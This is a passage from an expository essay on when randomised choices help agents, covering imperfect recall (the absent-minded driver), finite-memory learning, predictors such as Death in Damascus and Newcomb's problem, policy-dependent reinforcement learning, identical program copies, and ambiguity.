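Icard's second reason for randomising is that an agent that forgets things can gain from tossing a coin, even if it knows all the probabilities, has unlimited time to plan and faces no opponent. In forecasting and in medical trials, by contrast, the random draw worked because someone else could not know its result in advance.

The averaging argument is little help to an agent that cannot remember enough to carry out the best deterministic plan. It also assumes that every way of randomising is equivalent to picking at random from plans the agent could carry out, which can be false if the agent forgets.

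### Kuhn's theorem

A mixed strategy uses a single random draw at the start, while a behavioural strategy uses a fresh draw at every decision. A player has perfect recall if she never forgets anything she has observed or done. According to Kuhn's theorem, for every strategy of one kind, such a player has a strategy of the other kind that leads to the same sequences of events with the same probabilities, whatever the other players do.

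Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, give the formula for turning a mixed strategy into a behavioural one. After a history *h*, the player should take action *a* with probability

(probability of the plans that fit *h* and choose *a* next) / (probability of the plans that fit *h*).

Suppose the driver tosses one coin on Monday morning to choose between always stopping and never stopping. Each plan has probability ½, so in the behavioural version she stops at the first junction with probability ½. If she stopped there, only "always stop" fits the history, so she stops at every later junction too. She therefore tosses a coin at the first junction and repeats that choice at every later one, which she can do only if she remembers what she did.

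In the other direction, tossing a fresh fair coin at each of two junctions is the same as drawing one of four plans (stop twice, skip twice, stop then skip, skip then stop) with equal probability. Ten junctions would require 1,024 plans. If the junctions never end, there are infinitely many plans, and infinitely many of them follow no repeating pattern that a finite memory could store. Both halves of the theorem therefore rely on memory, and Randour (2025) writes in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that the theorem "crumbles under finite memory".

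### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example of the failure comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). In Zollman's version, a philosophy professor drives home past two identical barns and has to turn just after the second. Her mind wanders, so whenever she sees a barn she cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she turns at the first barn, she gets hopelessly lost, which is worth 0. If she turns at the second, she gets home, which is worth 3. If she never turns, she gets lost but soon notices, which is worth 1.

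If she could remember whether she had passed a barn, she would drive past the first, turn at the second and get 3. But she can't tell the barns apart, so under any deterministic plan she must do the same thing at both. Always turning is worth 0 and never turning is worth 1. If she tosses a coin at the office to choose between these plans, she gets at most 1 on average and never reaches home, because neither plan leads there.

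Tossing a fresh coin at each barn can get her home. If she turns with probability *p* each time, she turns at the second barn with probability (1 − *p*)*p* and never turns with probability (1 − *p*)². Her expected value is

3(1 − *p*)*p* + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = ¼, where it is 9/8. (In the more common version, described in Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, getting home is worth 4, and the best plan is to turn with probability ⅓.)

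Zollman considers this perhaps the strongest argument for randomising that he has examined up to that point. He adds that it supports randomising but not really mixing, since the coin lets the agent reach an outcome that neither fixed plan can.

The coin helps her much less than memory would. It raises her expected value from 1 to 1.125, while tying a knot in her handkerchief at the first barn would raise it to 3. She also doesn't need a coin, only something that can make her act differently in two places she cannot tell apart. For example, she could turn whenever the second hand of her watch is in the first quarter of the dial, which is a deterministic rule.

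A player who forgets her moves can also do better by drawing once at the start than by drawing at each move. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) describes a game in which a player must make matching moves in pairs without letting her opponent anticipate them. She knows how many moves have gone by but can't recall which ones she made. If she draws a list of matching pairs before the game starts, she can follow it without remembering her moves, so she never makes a mismatch and eventually wins with probability 1. If she draws each move afresh, her second move is independent of her first, and she can win at most half the time. The absent-minded driver couldn't use such a list, because she doesn't know which entry she has reached.

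### Will she keep to the plan?

Everyone in this debate can accept that turning with probability ¼ is the driver's best plan when she is at the office. The dispute is over whether she will still want to follow it when she sees a barn.

The difficulty arises even without a coin. Suppose she has decided never to turn, which is the better of her fixed plans. She will then pass both barns, so when she sees one, it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning now seems to be worth 1.5 on average and continuing only 1. She has learned nothing unexpected, yet she wants to change her plan. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the reasoning becomes circular if she goes on to infer that she would also have turned at the first barn, because this barn must then be the first and she should continue.

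Now suppose she follows the best plan. Over 16 typical evenings, she turns at the first barn on 4, turns at the second on 3 and drives past both on 9. She sees the first barn 16 times and the second 12 times, so when she sees a barn, the probability that it is the first is 16/28, or 4/7.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the example contains "no paradox or inconsistency". They argue that the driver at a barn controls only what she does there and takes her behaviour at the other barn as given.

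- Turning now is worth 3 if this is the second barn and 0 if it is the first, so on average it is worth 3/7 × 3 = 9/7.
- Continuing is worth 1 if this is the second barn. If it is the first, she will follow her plan at the second, which is worth ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 3/2. The average is 3/7 × 1 + 4/7 × 3/2 = 9/7.

Following the plan combines these two, so it is also worth 9/7, and she has no reason to change it. In this example, that is true only if she plans to turn a quarter of the time. If she planned to turn less often, she would prefer to turn whenever she saw a barn, and if she planned to turn more often, she would prefer to continue.

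The conflict that Piccione and Rubinstein describe appears if a change of mind applies at both barns. Suppose she keeps her belief that this is the first barn with probability 4/7 and considers switching to a new probability *p* for good. From the first barn, the new plan is worth 1 + *p* − 2*p*². From the second, it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. The average,

4/7 × (1 + *p* − 2*p*²) + 3/7 × (1 + 2*p*),

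is highest at *p* = 5/8, where it is about 1.45, compared with 1.29 for keeping to a quarter. But a driver who turns with probability 5/8 at every barn gets only 0.84 per evening, which is less than she would get by never turning. If she updates her beliefs to match the new plan and reconsiders, she moves to 7/16, and further rounds bring her to ½, where she gets 1.

Her mistake is to change her plan but keep a belief based on the old one. She thinks there is a 3/7 chance that she has reached the second barn because she expects to pass the first one three times in four. If the new plan had applied at the first barn too, she would have passed it only three times in eight. Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis avoids this mistake, so it is the better guide to what she should do. It leaves her indifferent between turning and continuing when she sees a barn, as players are at the equilibrium of matching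 pennies. Her reason to toss the coin therefore comes from the plan she made at the office.

Zollman argues that the driver cannot carry out her plan without at some point doing something she considers irrational, because at a barn turning is worth 9/7 and keeping to the plan is worth less. The lower figure seems to be the 9/8 that the plan is worth at the office, which is an average over evenings, while 9/7 is an average over barns. Her 16 evenings are worth 18 in total, or 9/8 each. An average over the 28 barns she sees counts the evenings with two barns twice, and those evenings are worth more than the rest, so it comes to 36/28, or 9/7. Keeping to the plan is therefore worth exactly as much as turning when both are measured at a barn.

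Counting in this way can change a probability without any new evidence. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability ½ at each of two exits. At the start, he thinks the car will leave at the first exit with probability ½. If he later notices that he is at an exit but cannot tell which, it is the first with probability ⅔, so the probability that the car leaves at the first exit falls to ⅓, even though he knew from the start that he would see an exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein replied to their critics that they had aimed to point out major problems with the usual model of such decisions.

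### Thirty-five stop signs

Like the absent-minded driver, who forgets where she is, an agent who forgets what she has done can gain from chance. Icard extends the stop-sign example to a driver who meets 35 stop signs. Skipping a sign still costs 2 on average, but each stop now adds more wear to the car than the last, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1ᴷ in total. The thirty-second stop adds 1.9 to the total and the thirty-third adds 2.1, so she should stop 32 times and skip 3 signs, in any order.

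To do this, she has to keep count. If she remembers nothing about what she has done, her only deterministic plans are to stop every time or never. If she skips each sign with probability *q*, her expected cost is

70*q* + (1.1 − 0.1*q*)³⁵,

which is lowest when *q* is about 0.08.

| Plan | Expected cost | Needs a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | about 70 | No |
| Always stop | 28.1 | No |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.08 | 27.4 | No |
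| Stop 32 times, skip 3 | 27.1 | Yes |

Using the coin saves her about three-quarters as much as counting would. She loses the rest because the number of signs she skips varies. She skips 2.8 on average, but on about one trip in 18 she doesn't skip any.

The example also requires the signs to look alike. A driver who can recognise three of them, say the ones outside the post office, the school and the bakery, can always skip those three. That plan is deterministic, needs no memory of what she has done and costs 27.1.

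### A learner with one bit of memory

Forgetting hurts an agent more when it has to learn from a long series of observations. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover studied this problem in the early 1970s, and Icard works through a small case. A coin lands heads with probability 0.99 or 0.9, both equally likely at the start. The learner watches the flips and has to keep guessing which probability is correct. It has only two memory states, one for each guess.

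With unlimited memory, the learner could count the tails and would almost certainly get the answer right eventually. With two memory states, a natural deterministic method is to guess 0.99 until the first tails and 0.9 from then on. Icard calculates that this learner is right 68 per cent of the time after 100 flips and 57 per cent after 200. By 500 flips it is hardly better than chance, because even the 0.99 coin has nearly always landed tails at least once by then, and the learner cannot return to guessing 0.99.

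The learner could change its guess back to 0.99 whenever the coin lands heads, but then its guess would depend only on the last flip. It would be right 54.5 per cent of the time, the best any deterministic learner with two states can do in the long run.

In Hellman and Cover's solution, the learner switches to guessing 0.9 after tails, and on each later heads it returns to guessing 0.99 with a probability of about 0.03. In the long run, it is right 77 per cent of the time whichever coin it is watching. Tails are so rare with the 0.99 coin that the learner usually returns to guessing 0.99 before the next one. With the 0.9 coin, another tails usually comes first.

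The best value for the return probability, when the coins land heads with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

√[(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₁*p*₂)],

which here is √(0.001/0.891) ≈ 0.034.

A deterministic learner could get a similar result by counting. Suppose it guesses 0.9 after any tails and returns to 0.99 only after ten heads in a row. It is right about 78 per cent of the time in the long run, but it needs eleven memory states, one for each number of heads from zero to nine and one for ten or more. If it returns after nine heads instead, it is right slightly less often than the randomised learner. The randomised learner doesn't need to count, because returning with a small probability after each heads also makes it wait, on average, for a long run of heads.

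No lottery over deterministic two-state learners could do this, because each of them is right at most 54.5 per cent of the time in the long run, and a lottery can only average their results. The randomised learner amounts to a lottery over deterministic learners with far more memory, but an agent with two states can't be any of those. A designer limited to two states would therefore build in a source of chance, even after working out all the probabilities in advance.

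### Pigeons that stopped following a pattern

The pigeons that learned to peck left, left, right, right were in an experiment by Armando Machado (1993), which Icard uses as evidence that animals randomise when memory runs short. The more evenly the birds used all the possible sequences of a given length, the more likely they were to get food.

For sequences of length one, the best method is to alternate between left and right, and pigeons routinely learned to do that. For length two, the best method is to repeat left, left, right, right, which uses all four pairs equally often. The pigeons learned this with slightly more difficulty. For length three, they would have had to repeat LLLRLRRR, because a cycle needs at least eight pecks to contain all eight triples. None learned it. Almost all instead came to peck in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from tossing a coin, which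 also balances the triples in the long run.

This fits the memory explanation well but doesn't rule out others. Icard acknowledges that the cycle is hard to find as well as hard to remember, so the birds may have lacked both the memory to follow it and the time to search for it. The result also doesn't show how the birds did it. Icard mentions evidence that the average firing rate of a neuron in the cortex reliably encodes a stimulus, while the exact timing looks random. This suggests that variable behaviour could be the default, which an animal suppresses when it learns a pattern, but he considers it an open question whether animals can use this noise when they need it.

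### Acting on what can be seen

Engineers face the same problem when a machine's sensors do not detect everything that matters. In a partially observed decision process, the agent may receive the same signal in several situations. If it remembers all its signals and actions, it can work out how probable each situation is and use those probabilities as its state. The theorem about Markov decision processes then applies, so the agent does not need to randomise. A memoryless agent cannot do this because it can only respond to the latest signal.

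Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that look identical to its camera. From the left room it should go right, and from the right room it should go left. A correct move scores 1. A wrong move scores −1, because the robot hits a wall and stays where it is. If it always goes right, it hits the wall on every step after at most one success, so its long-run average is −1 per step. The same is true if it always goes left. If it tosses a coin, half its moves are correct on average, so it averages 0. With one bit of memory, it can alternate between left and right, and after at most one collision it scores 1 on every step.

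Icard quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write in their textbook on artificial intelligence that in most single-agent cases one can do "much better with more sophisticated deterministic agents". The robot is an example, since it gains twice as much from a bit of memory as from the coin. But Icard's claim is about agents whose memory is fixed, and a robot that can't add a bit should toss the coin.

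For some goals, an agent can use chance instead of memory and do just as well. Randour gives the example of a controller that must visit each of two places infinitely often, choosing between them at a junction. A deterministic controller needs one bit to remember where it went last, while a memoryless one that tosses a coin at every visit to the junction succeeds with probability 1. He also stresses that for nearly all the standard single goals in this field, such as reaching a target, the best strategy needs neither memory nor chance.

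A short memory creates a need for randomness only if it is too short for the problem. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies players who base each move on the current state and at most the last *K* rounds, for example by always copying the opponent's last move. If all your opponents play like this, the current state and the last *K* rounds contain everything that could affect what they do next. You can treat those rounds as part of the state of a Markov decision process, so some deterministic strategy that remembers *K* rounds is a best reply. This no longer holds if an opponent randomly picks one of several such strategies at the start and keeps to it. Earlier rounds are then evidence about which strategy you are facing, and the best reply may need more memory than any of those strategies.

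### Where to put the randomness

An agent with finite memory can randomly choose its starting memory state, its actions, or what it remembers next. Hellman and Cover's learner randomizes only what it remembers next, because each memory state has a fixed guess. Main and Randour worked out which combinations of these three can produce behaviour that others can't.

In an agent with finite memory, a mixed strategy draws only the starting memory state at random, while a behavioural strategy draws only the actions. The two are equally powerful when the agent has perfect recall and unlimited memory. When memory is finite, behavioural strategies can do everything mixed ones can, though they may need exponentially more memory states, and they can also do things mixed ones can't. For example, an agent that draws its actions needs only one memory state to toss a coin at every step forever. An agent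 that draws only its starting state can't do this, because it chooses from a finite set of plans, which can't cover all the endless sequences the coin could produce.

An agent can do even more if it chooses both its starting state and its actions at random. Cristau and colleagues show this with a game in which one player hides and the other holds a single snowball. The hider loses if the thrower throws at the moment he runs, or if he never runs and she never throws. She wants some chance of winning whatever he does. If she randomizes only her actions, then at each step until she throws, her probability of throwing must get closer to zero without ever reaching it, which requires unlimited memory.

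If she can also choose her starting state at random, two states are enough. A coin toss decides whether she never throws or throws with probability ½ at each step. If the hider never runs, she wins whenever she starts in the state that never throws. If he might run at some step, there is a chance that she is in the throwing state, has not thrown yet and throws at that step.

An agent with limited memory is most powerful when it randomizes its memory updates and either its starting memory state or its actions. According to Main and Randour, randomizing all three makes it no more powerful.

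### Saving memory and saving time

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing suggested including a random element in a learning machine, and Icard notes that Turing anticipated the saving in memory. Turing's example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. You can try the numbers in order, or try numbers at random until one works. If you search at random, you don't have to keep track of what you have tried, but you may try the same number twice. If exactly one of the 151 numbers works and each is equally likely to be the one, searching in order takes 76 tries on average and searching at random takes 151.

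Icard's last example is a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different customers came in during the year but can't keep a list of thousands of names. Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy (1999) proved that no deterministic method using much less memory than a full list can give even an approximate answer for every possible sequence of visits, but a randomised method can. The owner randomly chooses a rule that turns each name into a number between 0 and 1, and remembers only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change it, because the same name always gives the same number. With 99 different customers, the smallest number is 1/100 on average, so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate of how many there were. This estimate is within a factor of two of the true count slightly less than half the time, but if she uses 100 rules and averages their smallest numbers before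 dividing, the typical error falls to about 10 per cent.

This looks more like the forecasting problem, although Icard treats it as another case in which a randomised method does better than any lottery over equally small deterministic ones. The owner chooses her rule at random but then follows it deterministically, and a rule fixed in advance would need no more memory. If she had a probability distribution over the sequences of visits, some fixed rule would therefore do at least as well on average. The random choice gives her a guarantee for every sequence, as it did for the forecaster.

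Computer scientists have also asked whether chance saves time. They call an algorithm fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast deterministic algorithm can solve. The class BPP contains those that a fast algorithm can solve by tossing coins, provided it is right with probability at least 0.99, say, on every input. Many researchers once hoped to find problems in BPP that were not in P. Most now believe that the two classes are the same, though nobody has proved it. For example, fast randomised tests for whether a number is prime appeared in the 1970s, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast deterministic one.

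If P equals BPP, Jaynes's dictum is roughly right about problems of this kind, because a deterministic method would always exist and would need at most moderately more work. That extra work could still be too much for an agent with little time.

Most theorists also believe that randomised algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can solve no more problems than deterministic ones (that the classes RL and L are equal). This doesn't contradict Hellman and Cover, because the theory ignores constant factors. It makes no distinction between the one bit needed for two memory states and the less than four bits needed for eleven, but that difference matters to an agent that has only one bit.

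## What should an agent do when it faces a predictor or copies of itself?

An agent with a perfect memory may still need to choose at random if someone has already predicted what it will do. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Weeks ago, Death predicted where the man would be and wrote the place in his book. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He dies if he is in the city named in the book and survives otherwise.

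Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death correctly predicts the choices of 99 in every 100 people who simply pick a city. Whichever city the man picks, only 1 per cent of people who choose as he does survive. But suppose Death can foresee that someone will toss a coin but not how it will land. If the man chooses the city by tossing a fair coin, he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, wherever Death is waiting.

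In the guarding example, the attacker watched the defender before he acted, so her strategy influenced his choice of target. Death, however, made his prediction before the man began to decide, so the man's choice can't change it. The choice is only evidence of what Death predicted, and philosophers disagree about whether the man should take that evidence into account when deciding.

### Good effects or good news

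Causal decision theory judges an option by what it would bring about. Evidential decision theory judges it by how good the news would be that the agent had taken it. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes the choice as one between aiming "for good effects or for good news". Both theories average utilities over states, but they use different probabilities:

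evidential value of *a* = Σₛ *p*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*a*, *s*)

causal value of *a* = Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* given that the agent does *a*, and the second sum is over states the agent cannot influence.

The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist replies that the $1,000,000 is already in the box or not, and that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way.

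Now let *d* be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus.

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0.1 | 10(1 − *d*) |
| Go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 10*d* |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 |

The coin's causal value is always the average of the two above it, so the averaging argument still holds and the coin can at best tie with the better option. Its evidential value is far above the average of their evidential values, because picking a city is evidence that Death is there, but tossing a coin is no evidence that he is in the city the coin selects.

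### Would you pay for the coin?

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the toss of an unpredictable coin for a small fee. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to 4.9, but a causal decision theorist would never pay. Lu goes through Ahmed's proof of this in *On Dicing with Death*. The causal values of the two cities add up to 10, so the better one is worth at least 5, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. Ahmed thinks paying is the only rational choice, and concludes that causal decision theory is false.

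Some causal theorists reply that the man's probabilities change as he thinks, and Brian Skyrms modelled this as a gradual process. Suppose the man is inclined to stay in Damascus, with probability 0.6. Since Death predicts well, the man should think that Death is in Damascus with probability about 0.6. That makes Aleppo worth 6 and Damascus 4, so he starts to lean towards Aleppo. He can settle only at one half, where both cities are worth 5 and a coin that costs anything is worth less.

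Causal theorists differ about what happens next. Harper (1986) argues in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* that the man will have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device" and needs no coin. James Joyce thinks he may simply pick either city. Frank Arntzenius describes a process of deliberation that ends in a mixed decision, but Plommer (2015) objects in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many such cases the process relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

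Harper also uses a test that Richard Jeffrey introduced. An option is ratifiable if no other option looks better once you suppose you have chosen it. Staying in Damascus fails because a man who has decided to stay should expect to find Death there, and fleeing to Aleppo fails for the same reason. An even mixture passes if it is free, because a man who has chosen it should think both cities equally good. Harper would allow the man to choose only ratifiable options, so he recommends the mixture. But the merchant's coin fails, because a man who has decided to buy it has no idea where Death is, so walking to Aleppo without it looks just as safe and saves him the price.

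If the man can choose at random without a coin, he has no reason to buy one. Ahmed's argument therefore works only if Death can predict how the man's indecision will end but not how the merchant's coin will land. *Dicing with death*, a reply on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, works through the four possibilities. If Death never errs and the fee is *f*, the average payoffs are as follows.

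| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided | Buying the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 5 | 5 − *f* |
| Only the coin | 5 | −*f* |
| Only how the indecision ends | 0 | 5 − *f* |
| Both | 0 | −*f* |

Refusing to pay is right in every row but the third. In that row, according to the blog post, causal decision theory doesn't recommend indecision either, because a man who knows he is undecided knows that he will die, so anything else looks better. But no other option is stable: if he settles on one city, the other looks better, and if he settles on the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee. The post suggests that the theory might need an extra rule for ranking unstable options, and that buying the coin comes first on one natural ranking.

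Lu doubts that the third row makes sense. If the man can't tell how his own indecision will end, it is unclear how Death could. Statistics about his past are a poor guide to his first meeting with Death, and a perfect simulation of his reasoning would stop at the same indecision. Even if Death has this power, Lu thinks the man should keep his money, and compares two goalkeepers who each save 99 per cent of penalties. The first reads the kicker's muscles during the kick, so a kicker with a gadget that randomises his shot at the last moment should use it, even if it leaves a small scar. The second predicts the shot when the kicker walks on to the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget can't help against the second keeper, who has already chosen a side, and that Death is like this keeper.

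Still, if the second keeper can't predict what the gadget will do, kickers who use it will score half their penalties, while the others will score one in a hundred. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would do badly in Ahmed's example, but attributes this to the strange situation.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the man makes his plan before Death makes the prediction. The plan then influences what Death writes, so a causal decision theorist would also plan to buy the coin. The remaining dispute is whether he should keep to the plan once Death has made the prediction. Ahmed's example is therefore a good reason to plan on tossing a coin, but a weaker reason to think the toss is still worth paying for after the prediction.

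### Predictors that foresee the toss or punish it

Zollman points out that the coin helps because Death doesn't know the result. If the man could choose Aleppo for certain without Death predicting it, he would be just as well off. He leaves his choice to the coin only because he has no other way to keep Death uncertain.

The man can therefore look at the coin and follow it without regret if Death's foresight ends before the toss. But if Death can also predict what he will do after seeing heads, then heads is bad news, and he will want to toss again.

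A predictor may also punish randomising. If Death is right with probability *c* about people who pick a city, picking has an evidential value of 10(1 − *c*), so tossing a coin is better only if the penalty for it is below 10*c* − 5. That limit is 4.9 when *c* = 0.99 and 1 when *c* = 0.6.

Schwarz describes a case in which Death correctly predicts a man's choice of city 60 per cent of the time, and Death's sister kills anyone who stays undecided. The man should pick a city, because that gives him a 40 per cent chance of survival and indecision gives him none. Yet neither city is ratifiable, because once he decides on one, the other seems to offer a 60 per cent chance. Harper accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation when no option is ratifiable, but this is little help to the man, who can see that picking either city is better than staying undecided.

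Nozick needed a penalty for randomising to keep Newcomb's problem intact. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever he thinks you are more likely than not to take it alone. If you take it alone with probability 0.51, the box will always contain $1,000,000, and 49 times in 100 you will also collect the other $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick therefore stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects you to randomise, which reduces the average to $490.

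### Learning when the environment reacts to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably get better results, because it prevents accidents. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. The result of driving carefully today then depends on the car's policy as well as on today's choice. Bell and colleagues extend Markov decision processes to cover such cases by letting rewards and next states depend on the policy.

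Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate each action's value and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, under which every action it takes is the best available given that policy. Under any other policy, another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would change its behaviour. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but it may not be the best policy.

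In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is worth 10 when full, the clear box is worth 5, and the chance that the opaque box is full equals the learner's probability *p* of taking it alone. The average reward is 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But for any fixed *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can only settle on always taking both, which earns 5. Randomising doesn't solve this problem, since a fair coin earns only 7.5.

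In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, but some learners can't reach it. One common method takes the action that currently looks best, except in a small fraction of random trials. It can't settle on a policy because it never mixes evenly, though it may still visit both cities equally often overall by switching between long spells in each. If it makes 1 per cent of its choices against its current favourite, it averages about 0.2 against a Death who knows its current policy, compared with 5 for a fair coin.

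Another method, softmax, gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions that look better. A setting called the temperature controls how even the probabilities are, and the learner lowers it over time. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a version of the problem in which going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns 6.7 on average. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy if it lowered the temperature slowly enough.

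However, Bell and colleagues prove that softmax never settles in a three-action environment they constructed. The only ratifiable policy in it is an even mixture of the actions, but a learner that comes close to that mixture tends to move away again.

Bell and colleagues also describe a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock earns 0, because the opponent always plays rock too. An even mixture averages −3. But a learner that settles on rock soon discovers that paper would win, then that scissors would beat paper, then that rock would beat scissors. In experiments, learners kept moving from one action to the next, and those that mostly took the action that looked best stayed longer with each. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither method can settle in this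 game, but they have not proved it.

The failures occur because the learners score individual actions while the environment responds to the whole policy. Estimating the value of each policy would avoid these failures in principle, but Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical that is.

### Two copies and two tasks

One way to predict a program is to run a copy of it. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives code for an environment that runs a copy of the learner to work out how the learner would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero.

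Copies can also share a goal. Suppose two identical programs receive the same information and each must choose task A or task B. They earn 1 if they choose different tasks and 0 if they choose the same one. Any deterministic rule makes them choose the same task, so they earn 0. If each program independently chooses A with probability *p*, they choose different tasks with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = ½, where they earn ½ on average.

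The copies have to toss their coins separately. They earn 0 if their designer tosses one coin and copies the result into both programs, or if both run the same pseudorandom generator from the same starting number. This is the absent-minded driver's problem again, because one rule has to produce different actions in two places that the agent can't tell apart.

As with the driver, a way to tell the two places apart works better than a coin. If the designer labels one program "1" and the other "2", the rule "1 takes A and 2 takes B" always earns 1. The programs can also make their own labels if they get more than one attempt. They toss coins until they choose different tasks, which takes two rounds on average, and then each keeps its task.

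A fixed rule for breaking ties works for a single agent, but it fails when identical programs need to choose different tasks. If each program thinks the other is equally likely to choose either task, A and B have the same causal value, and the theory lets it pick A. Because the programs are identical, both will then pick A.

One response is for each program to choose a rule for both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions treating exact copies as wholly under your "logical control". *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which accepts Ahmed's objection to causal decision theory, develops a related idea called functional decision theory. The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best result, given that everything running the same procedure produces the same output. For two programs with separate coins, the best output is "toss your coin". But the agent must consider what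 would happen if a mathematical function returned something other than its actual output, which is logically impossible. The paper leaves that problem to future work.

A mixture can also be best when a fixed rule earns something. In a game by Reed Richter, you and a partner who chooses as you do each pick one of two options. If you both pick the first, you get 10. If you pick differently, you get 100, and if you both pick the second, you lose 1,000. Richter thought you should pick the first and get 10. Harper answered that if your partner matches your probabilities but makes a separate draw, you should pick the first with probability 0.924. The two of you then pick differently about 14 per cent of the time and both pick the second about 0.6 per cent of the time, so you get 16.8 on average.

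### The luring lottery

Douglas Hofstadter ran a version with many players in *Scientific American* in 1983. Readers could send in as many entries as they liked. He would draw one entry at random, and its sender would win $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

Suppose 100 readers all reason in exactly the same way. If nobody enters, nobody wins. If everyone sends one entry, the prize is $10,000 and each reader expects to win $100 on average. If everyone sends two, each expects only $50. No deterministic rule that treats the readers alike gives each of them expected winnings above $100.

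If each reader sends one entry with probability *p* and otherwise stays out, the best value of *p* is about 1.5 per cent. There is then a 22 per cent chance that nobody enters, but the prize still averages about $520,000, or $5,200 per reader. If the readers could draw lots to choose a single entrant, the prize would be the full $1 million and each reader would win $10,000 on average.

Unlike the fair coin in the task game, this mixture isn't ratifiable. A reader who takes the others' 1.5 per cent as fixed expects about $346,000 from entering and nothing from staying out, so she will enter. If every reader reasons this way, each again expects only $100. Their prospects then get worse, because a reader who expects 99 entries from the others does best by sending 99 of her own, which gives her an even chance of about $5,050. She does best by matching whatever total she expects from the others,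 but the readers can't all do that.

The mixture therefore suits readers who know that the others will choose by the same rule, as copies would. But Hofstadter's readers were not copies of one another, and several entered numbers as large as a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros), which shrank the prize to practically nothing.

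## Should one randomise when the probabilities are unknown?

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and you don't know how many there are of each. You name a colour, draw a ball, and win a prize if the ball is that colour. Nobody is trying to predict your choice, but the averaging argument requires a single probability for each colour, and you don't have one.

If you name red, your chance of winning is the share of red balls, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the same goes for black. Now suppose you toss a fair coin to choose the colour. If the share of red balls is *q*, you win with probability

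½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

whatever *q* is. The coin raises your worst-case chance of winning from 0 to ½.

Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. The agent doesn't know which probabilities are right, so we represent her beliefs with a set of distributions instead of a single one. Daniel Ellsberg made such urns famous in 1961, and Howard Raiffa replied with the coin the same year. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the disagreement with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. You may bet on white, green or yellow.

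Many people bet on white because they know its chance is 49 per cent. No single probability distribution can justify that choice. If yellow has a chance of 49 per cent or less, green has at least 51, so one of the two must be better than white. Tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between green and yellow wins half the time for any mix of balls, which makes the bet on white look even worse. He meant this as a defence of expected utility, because someone with a coin need not avoid the unknown urn. But the argument also gives a cautious person a reason to use the coin.

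### Maximising the lowest expected value

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule for someone who doesn't know the probabilities in 1989. For each option, she finds the lowest expected value across all the distributions she considers possible, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. This is less cautious than looking only at the worst outcome, because she still uses whatever she knows about the probabilities.

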